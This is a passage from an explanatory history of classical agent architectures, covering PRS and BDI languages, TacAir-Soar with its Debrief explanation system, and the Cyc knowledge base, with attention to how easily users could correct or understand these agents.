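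PRS also had *metalevel* procedures for managing PRS itself. They could choose among several suitable procedures or decide which task should go first. The expression (goal *g*) was true if *g* was one of the system's current goals, so a procedure could check whether the system had a particular goal and act accordingly.

### A short program, cycle by cycle

In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a language based on PRS but much smaller. Bordini and colleagues note that it left out PRS's metalevel, its graph-shaped procedures, and its goals for keeping a condition true. AgentSpeak(L) began as an abstract language with an exact mathematical definition, which made its programs easier to reason about. Jason, a widely used BDI platform, runs an extended version of the language.

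De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, give the loop that most BDI interpreters share. In an AgentSpeak-style language, one cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect new events, such as sensor readings, messages and subgoals, and update the beliefs.
2. Find the *relevant* plans, whose trigger matches an event.
3. Keep the *applicable* ones, whose context is true according to the current beliefs.
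4. Choose one of these.
5. Push it onto an intention. A subgoal's plan goes on top of the plan that posted the subgoal, and any other event starts a new intention.
6. Run one step of one intention.

The delivery robot with two corridors can serve as an example. In AgentSpeak notation, a plus sign marks something new and an exclamation mark a goal, so +!at(*R*) means "a new goal to be at *R*". The robot has five plans:

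| Plan | Trigger | Context | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +!delivered(*X*, *R*) | holding(*X*) | !at(*R*); put_down(*X*) |
| P2 | +!at(*R*) | not blocked(north) | enter(north); reach(*R*) |
| P3 | +!at(*R*) | not blocked(south) | enter(south); reach(*R*) |
| P4 | +cancelled(*X*, *R*) | always true | drop_goal(delivered(*X*, *R*)); !stored(*X*) |
| P5 | +!stored(*X*) | near(locker) | put_in(locker, *X*) |

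The robot is holding a parcel and receives the goal delivered(parcel, room12). It has no beliefs about blocked corridors.

- **Cycle 1.** Only P1 is relevant, and its context is true, so it starts an intention. Its first step posts the subgoal !at(room12).
- **Cycle 2.** P2 and P3 are both applicable. The interpreter takes the one written first, P2, and pushes it on top of P1. The robot tries to enter the north corridor, but a closed glass door stops it and the action fails.
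- **Cycle 3.** The interpreter removes P2 and tries the remaining plan for the same subgoal, P3. The robot enters the south corridor.
- **Cycle 4.** A user sends a message cancelling the delivery. It becomes the belief cancelled(parcel, room12), which triggers P4 and starts a second intention. The interpreter gives each intention a step in turn, however, and it is the first one's turn. The robot goes on to room 12.
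- **Cycle 5.** P4 drops the delivery goal. The whole first intention goes with it, including the step that would have put the parcel down.
- **Cycle 6.** P4 posts its next subgoal, !stored(parcel).
- **Cycle 7.** Only P5 is relevant, and the robot is not near a locker. No plan is applicable, so the subgoal fails and P4 fails with it. The robot stands outside room 12 with the parcel and has no intentions left.

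An engineer who paused this program could see that the robot would try the glass door again on its next delivery, because the failed action in cycle 2 did not add the belief blocked(north).

The trace also depends on choices that differ between languages. JACK, a commercial BDI platform, automatically retries with another plan when one fails, whereas in Jason the programmer writes a separate plan to handle the failure. Logan's *An Agent Programming Manifesto* notes that having intentions take turns is a common default, and here it delays the user's correction. If the message had come one cycle later, the robot would have put the parcel down before dropping the goal. To give cancellations priority in Jason, a programmer would have to replace the function that selects intentions, working in Java rather than in the agent language.

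### Thruster faults on the Space Shuttle

PRS could handle such ordering problems inside its own language, and its best-known application depended on this ability. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, applied PRS to the shuttle's reaction control system, the small jets that turn the spacecraft. They ran two copies of PRS. One, RCS, held malfunction procedures much as they appeared in the shuttle's manuals. The other, INTERFACE, interpreted sensor readings and prompted the astronauts to move valve switches.

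In one scenario, a pressure sensor on a propellant tank sticks at 170 pounds per square inch (psi) while the tank's other sensor correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and RCS requests the tank's pressure from INTERFACE. INTERFACE must now answer the request and investigate why the sensors disagree. If it answered first, it would average the two readings and report about 207 psi, which is wrong.

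The programmers had marked certain procedures as "safety handlers", and a metalevel procedure gave these priority over everything else. INTERFACE waits a few seconds in case the disagreement is a passing glitch, then rejects the sensor reading 170 because that is outside the normal range. INTERFACE then reports 245 psi, and RCS concludes that the alarm was false. Meanwhile, another procedure applies a flight rule. The shuttle's computers rely on the rejected sensor to detect excess pressure, so that protection is now lost.

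In another scenario, a regulator fails and the pressure rises above 300 psi. PRS has the valves on both supply lines closed, identifies the faulty regulator, and has the valve on the other line opened. That valve should then go back under computer control, but the computers would shut it again if the pressure were still above 300 psi. PRS therefore suspends its intention to hand back control, attends to other work, and resumes the intention when the pressure has fallen.

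Georgeff and Ingrand also report that PRS is guaranteed to detect any new event within a bounded time. A user can extend the guarantee to the system's response if the timing of the metalevel procedures can be analysed. STRIPS had no comparable guarantee because the length of its search was unpredictable.

Georgeff and Ingrand describe tests of the shuttle system on a simulator built for the purpose, and they state that critical research problems remained before PRS would be reliable enough for real space operations. The handful of scenarios tested shows that the design can handle interacting faults, but gives little idea of how PRS would cope with a fault the manuals didn't cover. Later writers on BDI agents still often list the shuttle system among the approach's successes.

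### When an agent may give up

PRS could store an intention, but Bratman's theory also calls for a policy for when to drop it. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. A goal can also depend on a reason, such as the user still wanting the result, and the agent may drop the goal when it stops believing that the reason holds.

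Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave three rules in a logic of branching time, where each moment has several possible futures. Let BEL(φ) mean that the agent believes φ, GOAL(φ) that it has φ as a goal, and ◇φ that φ comes true at some point in at least one possible future. An agent that intends to bring about φ keeps the intention until the condition in the second column holds:

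| Commitment | Condition for dropping the intention | What a user can do to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Convince it that φ is already true |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or not BEL(◇φ) | Do that, or convince it that φ is no longer possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(◇φ) | Convince it that φ is already true, or remove the goal |

The third column shows how correctable the robot is under each rule. Suppose the user has changed her mind about the parcel. She can stop a blindly committed robot only by telling it that the parcel has arrived, which is false and will mislead it later. She could stop a single-minded robot with the same false report or by claiming that both corridors had closed for good. Telling either robot that she no longer wants the delivery has no effect, because that does not bear on whether the parcel has arrived or could arrive. Telling the open-minded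 robot can stop it, provided that the program removes a goal when the user withdraws it.

Open-minded agents can also respond to impossibility, although the rule does not mention it. In some versions of the logic, an agent can have φ as a goal only if it believes that φ is possible. If it stops believing this, it must drop the goal, and it then drops the intention too.

These rules are specifications, and an interpreter may not follow them. System builders objected that BDI logics could not be computed efficiently, and in 1995 Rao and Georgeff responded by building practical systems that gave up some of the logic's expressive power. According to Logan, an agent on most platforms will not, by default, drop a goal until it has tried every available plan, which he calls blind commitment. De Silva and colleagues write that many languages treat a goal as something to do, with no built-in link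 to the agent's beliefs, so no change of belief will cancel it. Some, including PRS and Jadex, let the programmer attach a condition under which the agent should drop the goal.

The delivery robot could be stopped because its programmer had written P4. Without that plan, the cancellation would have been visible among the robot's beliefs, but the robot would still have delivered the parcel. Logan reports another gap. When he wrote, neither Jason nor 2APL, a similar language, had a command that returned the agent's current intentions. An engineer could inspect them from outside with debugging tools, but the agent could not easily take them into account in its plans, for example to turn down a goal that conflicted with work in progress. Bratman had made filtering out such goals one of the main functions of intentions.

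### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its commitments. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid designed for experiments on agents. Holes, each worth a number of points, appeared at random and disappeared after a time. The agent earned a hole's points by reaching it before it disappeared. Its effectiveness was its score divided by the total value of all the holes that had appeared.

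Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before making another, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they abandoned holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones nearby. Longer planning times favoured bold agents. Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that reacted to particular events. An agent that abandoned its plan when its target disappeared did better than one that carried on, which supports single-minded over blind commitment.

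The agents were given complete knowledge of the grid, so they could recognise a significant change without effort. A robot that has to find out whether a corridor is open would benefit less from the same policy. The score also did not account for human correction. If a robot's program checks for withdrawn goals only when it reconsiders its plan, boldness sets the longest delay before a user's cancellation takes effect. The number of steps that earns the most points may delay cancellation longer than a user would accept in an emergency.

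### What the plan library leaves out

A hand-written plan library keeps each decision quick, since the interpreter only has to match triggers and test contexts, but the agent has no response when no plan applies. When a subgoal fails for this reason, many interpreters return to the goal above it and try another way to achieve that goal. If they reach the top without finding one, the agent gives up. Stopping is tolerable for a robot carrying a parcel but would be a poor outcome for a spacecraft with a leaking propellant tank.

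De Silva and colleagues describe a measure of the gap from Max Waters and co-workers, who defined an intention's *coverage* as how completely the available plans deal with the situations that could arise. Their scheduler runs intentions with low coverage first, because a change in the world is most likely to leave those without a usable plan. This makes better use of an incomplete plan library but does not add plans to it.

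Some researchers have added a planner so that the agent can generate new plans as it runs. This requires an accurate description of each action's effects, and the planner faces the same search problems as STRIPS. Other researchers have used machine learning to adjust the conditions under which a plan applies.

Developers can write a plan's trigger and context without referring to any other plan, so they can add P6 without changing P1 to P5. Logan points out that this independence ends when they want the agent to choose intelligently between plans. If they add a test of whether a plan suits the agent's other commitments, each new plan may require changes to that test to specify when the agent should prefer that plan and what it conflicts with. XCON's maintainers faced a similar problem with their thousands of interacting rules.

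Hand-written plans are also harder to predict in combination than individually. Suppose a goal has three alternative plans, each of which posts three subgoals. Each subgoal has three plans with three subgoals of their own, and each of those has three plans made up of simple actions. That makes 3 + 27 + 243 = 273 plans, which a person could read in a day or two. A bottom-level subgoal can be achieved in 3 ways, a middle-level one in 3 × 3³ = 81, and the top goal in 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323, even if nothing fails. A user can foresee how the agent will handle one subgoal in a known situation, but no one can test every combination of plans. This is partly why researchers turned to automated proofs about BDI programs.

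### Why few developers adopted BDI languages

Logan collected several surveys on the use of these languages. Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum ran one online in 2008 and received 25 responses about agent systems built for industrial use. Two of the projects (8%) had led to large-scale deployment, and 56% had produced a prototype or laboratory demonstration. At most 24% had used a BDI language. The survey went out on an academic mailing list, and only 8% of the responses came from industry, so it may have missed commercial work.

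The second survey, published by Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer in 2014, covered 152 applications. They classed 46 as mature, and only 10% of these, about five systems, clearly used a BDI platform, which in every case was JACK. Most of the 152 were about coordination among many agents, and 9% focused on what the survey called intelligent agents. Müller and Fischer warned that their call for participation had favoured multi-agent work and that some entries did not name a platform. Even if the true share of mature systems using a BDI platform were twice as high, there would be nine or ten of them almost thirty years after PRS.

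The surveys count systems but do not explain why the numbers are low. Michael Winikoff, who works on BDI languages himself, based his explanation partly on the industry tracks of the field's main conference. Most of the applications presented there did not need BDI agents, and industrial involvement had declined between 2007 and 2012. He advised researchers to stop designing new agent languages and to work on interaction among agents. He also thought that a lack of ways to assure the behaviour of such systems was holding back adoption.

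Logan replies that this advice could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers may be building coordination systems because agent languages offer too little support for building intelligent individual agents, and researchers will never develop that support if they abandon the area too. He accepts that assurance is a valid concern but considers it outside the scope of his paper.

Koen Hindriks, who designed the agent language GOAL, put more weight on support for developers. He wanted better tools and testing, languages that were faster and easier to use, and easier access to other AI techniques. Logan replies that these improvements are desirable but do not explain the low take-up. Programmers adopted C++ even when its tools were worse than those for C, because it made certain kinds of program easier to write.

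Logan thinks BDI languages give programmers no comparable reason to switch. Their common features amount to choosing a ready-made plan and trying another if it fails, which a programmer can reproduce in an ordinary language with a little extra work. The harder decisions are which applicable plan is best, which intention to run next, whether two intentions will interfere and when to abandon a goal. Most platforms leave these to the developer and generally have no built-in way to represent costs, deadlines or resources. Planning had also become much faster since PRS appeared. By 2012 the best planners could solve more than half of a set of competition problems in under a tenth of a second, which weakened the original case for relying on stored plans.

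The delivery robot supports part of Logan's argument, since it was worst at choosing which intention to run first, and that choice is on his list. But the evidence on adoption does not clearly favour his explanation. All five mature BDI systems in the 2014 survey used JACK, a supported commercial product whose core features were much like those of its free competitors. Its lead therefore fits Hindriks's emphasis on developer support at least as well as Logan's explanation, although five systems are too few to settle the question. Logan also mentions evidence that BDI languages can make programmers significantly more productive than Java does. He replies that faster development matters only if many applications need little beyond the core features, and that there is little sign of this. A fair test, which neither survey could provide, would add the missing capabilities to one language and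 better tools to another, then count how many programmers switched to each.

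## TacAir-Soar and Debrief: rule-based pilots that explain their decisions

When several plans applied, the BDI delivery robot took the one written first, and when none applied it gave up. Soar, an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, treats both situations as problems to reason about. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California used Soar to build TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft. An add-on called Debrief answered questions about the program's decisions after a mission.

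### How Soar makes a decision

Soar keeps its current data, including sensor readings, conclusions and goals, in working memory. Its long-term knowledge is a set of production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, make this change". On each cycle, every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. Some rules propose *operators*, possible actions that range from switching a radar mode to carrying out a whole mission. Others add preferences, such as "turning left is better than turning right". When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects an operator.

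Sometimes the preferences do not determine a choice, and Soar reaches an *impasse*. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists the causes as a tie, a conflict, a rejection or a missing choice. Soar then opens a subgoal, where it uses its rules and operators to work out what to do.

In a simplified version of a choice that TacAir-Soar pilots faced, a fighter must intercept an enemy aircraft and is flying to the right of the enemy's line of flight.

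1. Rules propose two operators, approaching on the right and approaching on the left.
2. No rule prefers either, so there is a tie, and Soar opens a subgoal.
3. In the subgoal, Soar works out what each approach would involve. Going left means crossing the enemy's path, which another rule marks as a disadvantage.
4. The subgoal returns a preference for the right, and Soar selects that operator.
5. Soar stores a new rule: if the fighter is intercepting an aircraft, is to the right of its line of flight and could approach on either side, prefer the right.

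The new rule is a *chunk*. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. Soar finds a chunk's conditions by tracing back from the subgoal's result, through the rules that produced it, to data that existed before the subgoal opened. The fighter's fuel level does not become a condition, because no rule on that path examined it. In the next similar intercept, the chunk fires at once, so there is no impasse.

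Chunks can make an agent harder to correct. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that Soar can use a rule after learning it once, whereas ACT-R has to learn it several times first. Chunking also only adds rules, as Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) explain in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. Suppose a programmer decides that crossing an enemy's path is acceptable and deletes the rule against it. The chunk still fires, and because it prevents the impasse, Soar never opens the subgoal where her correction would matter. She has to find the chunk and delete it too.

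### Pilots for a simulated war

The US military wanted simulated battlefields with about 50,000 vehicles and at most about 1,000 human participants. Its existing "semi-automated" forces could carry out simple manoeuvres but needed constant management by human controllers, each of whom took about six months to train. Work on TacAir-Soar began in 1992 to produce simulated pilots that needed no such management.

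A TacAir-Soar pilot broke its mission into smaller steps, called operators, as it flew. To carry out the mission, it had to intercept an enemy, which required using a missile, which required reaching a firing position. To reach that position, it might have to turn to gain sideways distance from the enemy's line of flight. When an operator was too complex to apply directly, this created an impasse and opened a subgoal for the next operator. Developers could display this stack of goals beside the map to see why an aircraft was turning.

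The goal stack could also mislead people reading it. Soar allowed only one goal hierarchy at a time, but a pilot might need to interpret an enemy's manoeuvre while turning into position to fire. The developers put the second task at the bottom of the existing stack, beneath the turn, so the pilot appeared to be interpreting the manoeuvre in order to turn. Soar also treated the added task as dependent on the goals above it, and discarded it when one of them ended. The developers kept such tasks very short to limit the problem.

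TacAir-Soar's largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour operational training exercise. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft and more than 95% of its 722 assigned sorties, or individual flights. This was a far bigger operation than anything Shakey or the shuttle version of PRS attempted. However, TacAir-Soar's pilots did not have to interpret camera images, which had been Shakey's greatest difficulty, because the simulator supplied data such as altitude as numbers.

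The following year, TacAir-Soar flew over 200 sorties alongside human trainees in a five-day exercise called RoadRunner. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, reports that the program's aircraft shot down more enemy planes than the trainees did on the first two days. The organisers wanted the program's aircraft to attack air defences and airfields, but they kept having to abandon those missions to defend themselves. By the end of the week, the trainees had improved enough that the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets. One trainee who had lost his leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance. The paper offers this as evidence that the program's flying was hard to tell from a person's, but it is a single incident in a confused battle.

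In a demonstration later that year, a human pilot was leading a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice when his imprecise wording caused it to fly out of sight. He ordered it to turn to heading 270, but it stayed on its course and asked him to authenticate himself, because procedure required pilots to verify unknown directives with a code. The rule was a sensible protection against false orders, but here it delayed a legitimate correction.

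### What the rules cost

By early 1995, TacAir-Soar had about 1,700 rules and 200 operators and could fly three types of aircraft on three kinds of air-to-air mission. The team had spent about two years getting that far, including the time to learn about air combat and build the supporting software. If the team averaged five full-time people, which is only a guess, the work took about ten person-years, or a little over one working day per rule. For the 1997 exercise, the developers planned for 16 types of mission and as many as 50 types of aircraft, though many of the aircraft were similar.

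The knowledge in the rules came from military doctrine and interviews with experts. Nielsen and colleagues describe hyperlinks from the rules to these sources, so that a reviewer could check where a behaviour came from. Experts also watched simulated fights and criticised what the simulated pilots did. Air combat suits this method better than most subjects because air forces write their tactics down, brief pilots before each mission and use standard phrases on the radio. Cyc's developers, who tried to write down everyday knowledge, had no comparable manuals.

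All the pilots used the same rules and differed mainly in their mission and vehicle settings, so the work of writing the rules was spread over many aircraft. Adding an aircraft took more computing power but hardly any new rules, but a new kind of mission, such as supporting ground troops, meant consulting the experts again and writing more.

Researchers have tried to reduce this work. Van Lent and Laird's *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* describes Observo-Soar, which learned task knowledge by watching an expert, who only had to demonstrate the task. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Its case study is the water-jug puzzle, which involves measuring out a quantity by filling, emptying and pouring between jugs and requires far less knowledge than a combat mission. An expert would still have to check whether rules generated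 for a combat mission matched what good pilots do.

### Why learning did not remove the cost

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, mostly saves computation rather than programmers' labour, because a chunk stores a conclusion that the existing rules could already reach. In the intercept example, Soar learned to prefer the right only because a programmer had already written that crossing the enemy's path was bad. If nobody has written anything about refuelling in flight, Soar cannot get the missing facts by reasoning about it in a subgoal. TacAir-Soar had little need even for the saving in computation, because its developers gave it enough expert rules to avoid long deliberation at critical moments.

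Learned rules also use computing time, since the program must keep checking whether they apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that the total benefits of a rule for guiding search must outweigh the total effort of testing whether it applies. Their planner, PRODIGY, therefore learned selectively. The risk that learning makes a program slower became known as the *utility problem*.

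Tambe and colleagues measured how chunking affected Soar's speed. They ran eight tasks before and after chunking and compared the number of actions performed by rules, the time per action and the total time spent matching rules. The speed-up is the matching time before chunking divided by the matching time after it, so a figure below 1 means Soar became slower.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
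|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.04 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.22 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.27 |

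Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. But in the magic-square task, five new rules slowed each action so much that total matching time quadrupled.

The slowdown came from the form of particular chunks. Suppose a rule applies when there is a chain of *k* connected points starting from the current position, and each point has *b* connections. To find every match, Soar may have to build

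*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵏ

partial chains. With four connections per point and a chain of eight links, that is 87,380 partial chains for one rule. In the worst case the matching problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth for every rule. Soar also has to complete the match before it can go on, so further knowledge about the task cannot cut the search short.

The number of rules seems to have mattered much less. By 1993 Robert Doorenbos had shown that Soar could handle hundreds of thousands of chunks. Expensive chunks were also uncommon. Among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, Tambe and his co-authors found only the four slow ones in the table. The measurements therefore show that nobody could guarantee learning wouldn't slow Soar down, though they don't show that it usually did. Even an occasional 25-fold delay is unacceptable for a pilot that has to dodge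 a missile.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom solved the problem by restricting the rule language so that the time needed to match any chunk stayed within a linear bound. People then had to rewrite some task descriptions in this less expressive notation, which added back a little of the work that learning was supposed to save.

Hand-written rules can take a lot of computation for the same reason, but a programmer can notice the problem and rewrite them. TacAir-Soar's developers rewrote such rules and moved frequent calculations, such as an enemy's bearing, into ordinary C code. One workstation could then run four pilots that stayed within plausible human reaction times 94% of the time, or six that did so 75% of the time. But moving calculations into C meant that some steps in a pilot's reasoning no longer appeared in the rules.

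### How Debrief found the reasons for a decision

After a mission, pilots usually describe what happened and justify their main decisions in a debriefing. Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) described Debrief, a program that let TacAir-Soar's rule-based pilots do the same. A user could pick a statement from the mission summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reason, which Debrief found by experiment.

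Debrief needed experiments to explain TacAir-Soar's decisions, even though the agent was made of readable rules. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, and many dealt with details of the program that meant nothing to a pilot. An engineer could open the file and read the rules, but a program running in Soar could not examine its own, because Soar's designers wanted it to have the same limited insight into its memory that people have into theirs. Debrief was written in Soar and had the same restriction. Even a complete trace would have shown only which facts the rules used, not whether the decision would have been different if one of those facts had been absent.

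For the decision to use weapons, Debrief worked as follows:

1. **Recall.** During the mission, it had recorded important operators and the changes in working memory that accompanied them. It now used these records to reconstruct the situation at the moment of the decision.
2. **Replay.** It ran TacAir-Soar's own rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the aircraft, and confirmed that they selected the same operator, Employ-Weapons.
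3. **Change.** It removed one item from the situation and ran the rules again. If they selected a different operator, that item had mattered. When the item was a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tested the object's properties in the same way.
4. **Report.** It turned the factors that mattered into sentences and diagrams.

Debrief counts an item in a situation as a reason for a decision if removing the item changes which operator the rules select. To explain the choice of Employ-Weapons, it replayed seven altered situations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which of its properties did. The reasons it found were that the pilot had radar contact with the aircraft, knew it to be hostile, had met the rules of engagement and had chosen a path for the intercept. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have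 flown towards the enemy to close the distance. When asked why the rules of engagement had been met, it reported that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that electronic means had identified it and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

Chunking was much more useful during debriefing than during flight. Each replay produced a chunk that recorded which features had led to the result. If those features were still present after the next change, the chunk supplied the answer without another replay. The chunks also applied to later questions about similar decisions.

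Debrief came close to giving faithful explanations, because it tested the rules that had made the decision instead of a separate model of them. But a programmer had to specify which parts of working memory were relevant to explanation, and nothing outside that list could appear as a reason. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief could also miss the reason for a decision that depended on the absence of something, unless the developers had recorded the absence explicitly, for instance with the value "unknown". And because Debrief removed items one at a time, it could miss reasons that were interchangeable. If a pilot may fire after either electronic or visual identification and has both, removing either one changes nothing, so Debrief would list neither, even though the pilot could not have fired without at least one.

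Debrief had over 1,700 rules, about as many as TacAir-Soar had a year later. It could describe or explain 66 types of event, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. Much of it did not depend on air combat, so a developer could reuse it with another agent. But it was a large program to write in order to explain another program whose rules were already readable.

Johnson had fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve try Debrief. They found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance and building confidence in it. They also kept wanting to question the statements in Debrief's answers, which led Johnson to add explanations of beliefs. The evaluation was informal, with no comparison group and no count of errors that the pilots caught. It is good evidence that pilots wanted explanations, but it doesn't show that Debrief helped them tell a sound decision from a bad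 one. Experts who later worked with TacAir-Soar could inspect its decisions as it ran but still wanted a clearer picture of what had gone into them, so its developers built a graphical display of each agent's view of the situation.

In 2010, Joost Broekens, Maaike Harbers and their co-workers published a more controlled experiment on BDI agents. They wrote three procedures for generating explanations from an agent's beliefs and goals, then asked 30 people to rate the results for usefulness and naturalness. The ratings supported their hypothesis that different kinds of action need different kinds of explanation, so a designer cannot always explain actions by beliefs or always by goals. Neither scale measures faithfulness, so a plausible explanation that names the wrong goal could score well on both. The same problem affects the reasoning that language models write out.

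### Reasons behind the rules

Debrief could find the facts a decision depended on, but it could not explain why the rules were good ones. Researchers had already met this problem in MYCIN, a 1970s program that used rules to diagnose infections and recommend treatment. Doctors were unwilling to take its advice on trust, so its developers made it show the rules behind each conclusion. William Clancey tried to use those rules for teaching and found that they left out most of what a student needed to know. One rule, for example, advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and discolours them, but nobody had put that in the program, so a trace could show only that the rule had fired because the patient was five. A doctor would need to know the reason for the rule to judge when a dangerous infection justified an exception.

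A later military system had the same limitation. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an army training game in which a user could replay a mission, click on a soldier and ask what his platoon was doing. The soldier could answer that the platoon was clearing a building by first securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. He could not explain why the perimeter had to come first, because the program stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it.

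Early versions of the game also explained what smaller units were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep users' attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not follow army doctrine. Removing them hid behaviour that an inspector would want to see, without correcting it.

van Lent and colleagues considered adding a written justification to every task, but thought this unwieldy because someone would have to supply a new one whenever a task changed. They preferred to encode the basic principles of the subject and have a planner derive the behaviour from them. The program could then answer a "why" question by retracing the derivation, and its explanations would match its behaviour because both came from the same source. They had not built such a system, and it would still depend on people to write down the principles and on a planner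 that could find its way from them to a workable plan.

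## Cyc: writing common knowledge by hand

Cyc is a large store of hand-written beliefs with a program that reasons over them. It mostly answers questions when asked and has no robot or aircraft to control, so it is not a full agent, but it is included here as the largest test of whether people can write down what an agent needs to believe. TacAir-Soar's rules took roughly a working day each, even though its subject already had manuals. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, wanted to record the obvious facts that manuals leave out. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

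### Assertions, contexts and reasoners

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff find things to write. They take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head is wet. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't, and the writer generalises this to "animals have heads". She adds that nothing has more than one head, that two horses never share one, and that a horse keeps the same head for life. The staff enter each statement, or *assertion*, in CycL, a logical language that can also express statements about other statements, such as what Jane believes about Tom's plans. Nearly all assertions are true only by default, so Cyc can allow exceptions such as a two-headed calf without contradiction.

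Some statements are true in one setting and false in another. Cyc puts them in separate contexts called *microtheories*, about 10,000 of which have names. It can list several Jedi in the Star Wars microtheory but none in the real-world one. A microtheory also holds the assumptions that all its assertions share, so statements about 2023 don't each have to repeat the year.

A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything written in CycL, but it is extremely slow. Cyc's developers therefore wrote faster reasoners for particular kinds of problem. One stores in advance everything that each place lies within, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following a long chain of locations. Another balances chemical equations. There were 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached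 the general prover and timed out. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This solution created more work for people. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid such long deductions, and often writes another reasoner based on their answer.

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus work through a question that a child could answer: if a person sees their daughter take her first step, is that person smiling? Call the parent Ruth, the daughter Mia and the event *e*. In simplified notation, Cyc starts with daughter(Ruth, Mia), sees(Ruth, *e*) and first_step(*e*, Mia), and applies six everyday rules:

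| Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A person's daughter is one of their children | child(Ruth, Mia) |
| People love their children | loves(Ruth, Mia) |
| Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what | knows(Ruth, *e*) |
| A first step is a significant accomplishment | accomplishment(*e*, Mia) |
| Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy | happy(Ruth) |
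| When something makes you happy, you smile | smiling(Ruth) |

The table is also the explanation. A user who asks why Ruth is smiling gets these steps in slightly stilted English.

Ruth might be at a funeral. Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the more specific argument, so a rule that people keep a straight face at funerals would take precedence. If nobody has written that rule, Cyc will conclude that she is smiling.

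Longer arguments are riskier, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all hundred hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, but a user can't assume an answer is reliable just because every step is visible.

### The forecast and the bill

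Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, hoped that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck would ease as Cyc's knowledge base grew. They argued that people learn new things by comparing them with what they already know, so a system that knows more can learn more easily. Someone adding a rule could copy a similar one and edit it. If Cyc already held the analogy between treating a disease and fighting a war, it could draft a medical rule itself from one about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines.

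Cyc's developers planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand it. Most articles were one paragraph long, and they estimated that entering the data at a paragraph a day would take about 150 person-years. They hoped to nearly finish within a decade. The estimate excluded the researchers' own slower work on the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common sense. In 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, and the plan depended on that number falling to about one for every ten articles.

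Lenat had been more cautious in private. According to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, which reproduces a later magazine profile, he had estimated that the project would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a low chance of success. He became more optimistic in public, predicting around 1990 that by about 1995 Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading. In a 1994 interview, WIRED's *CYC-O*, he said that all existing programs still lacked common sense.

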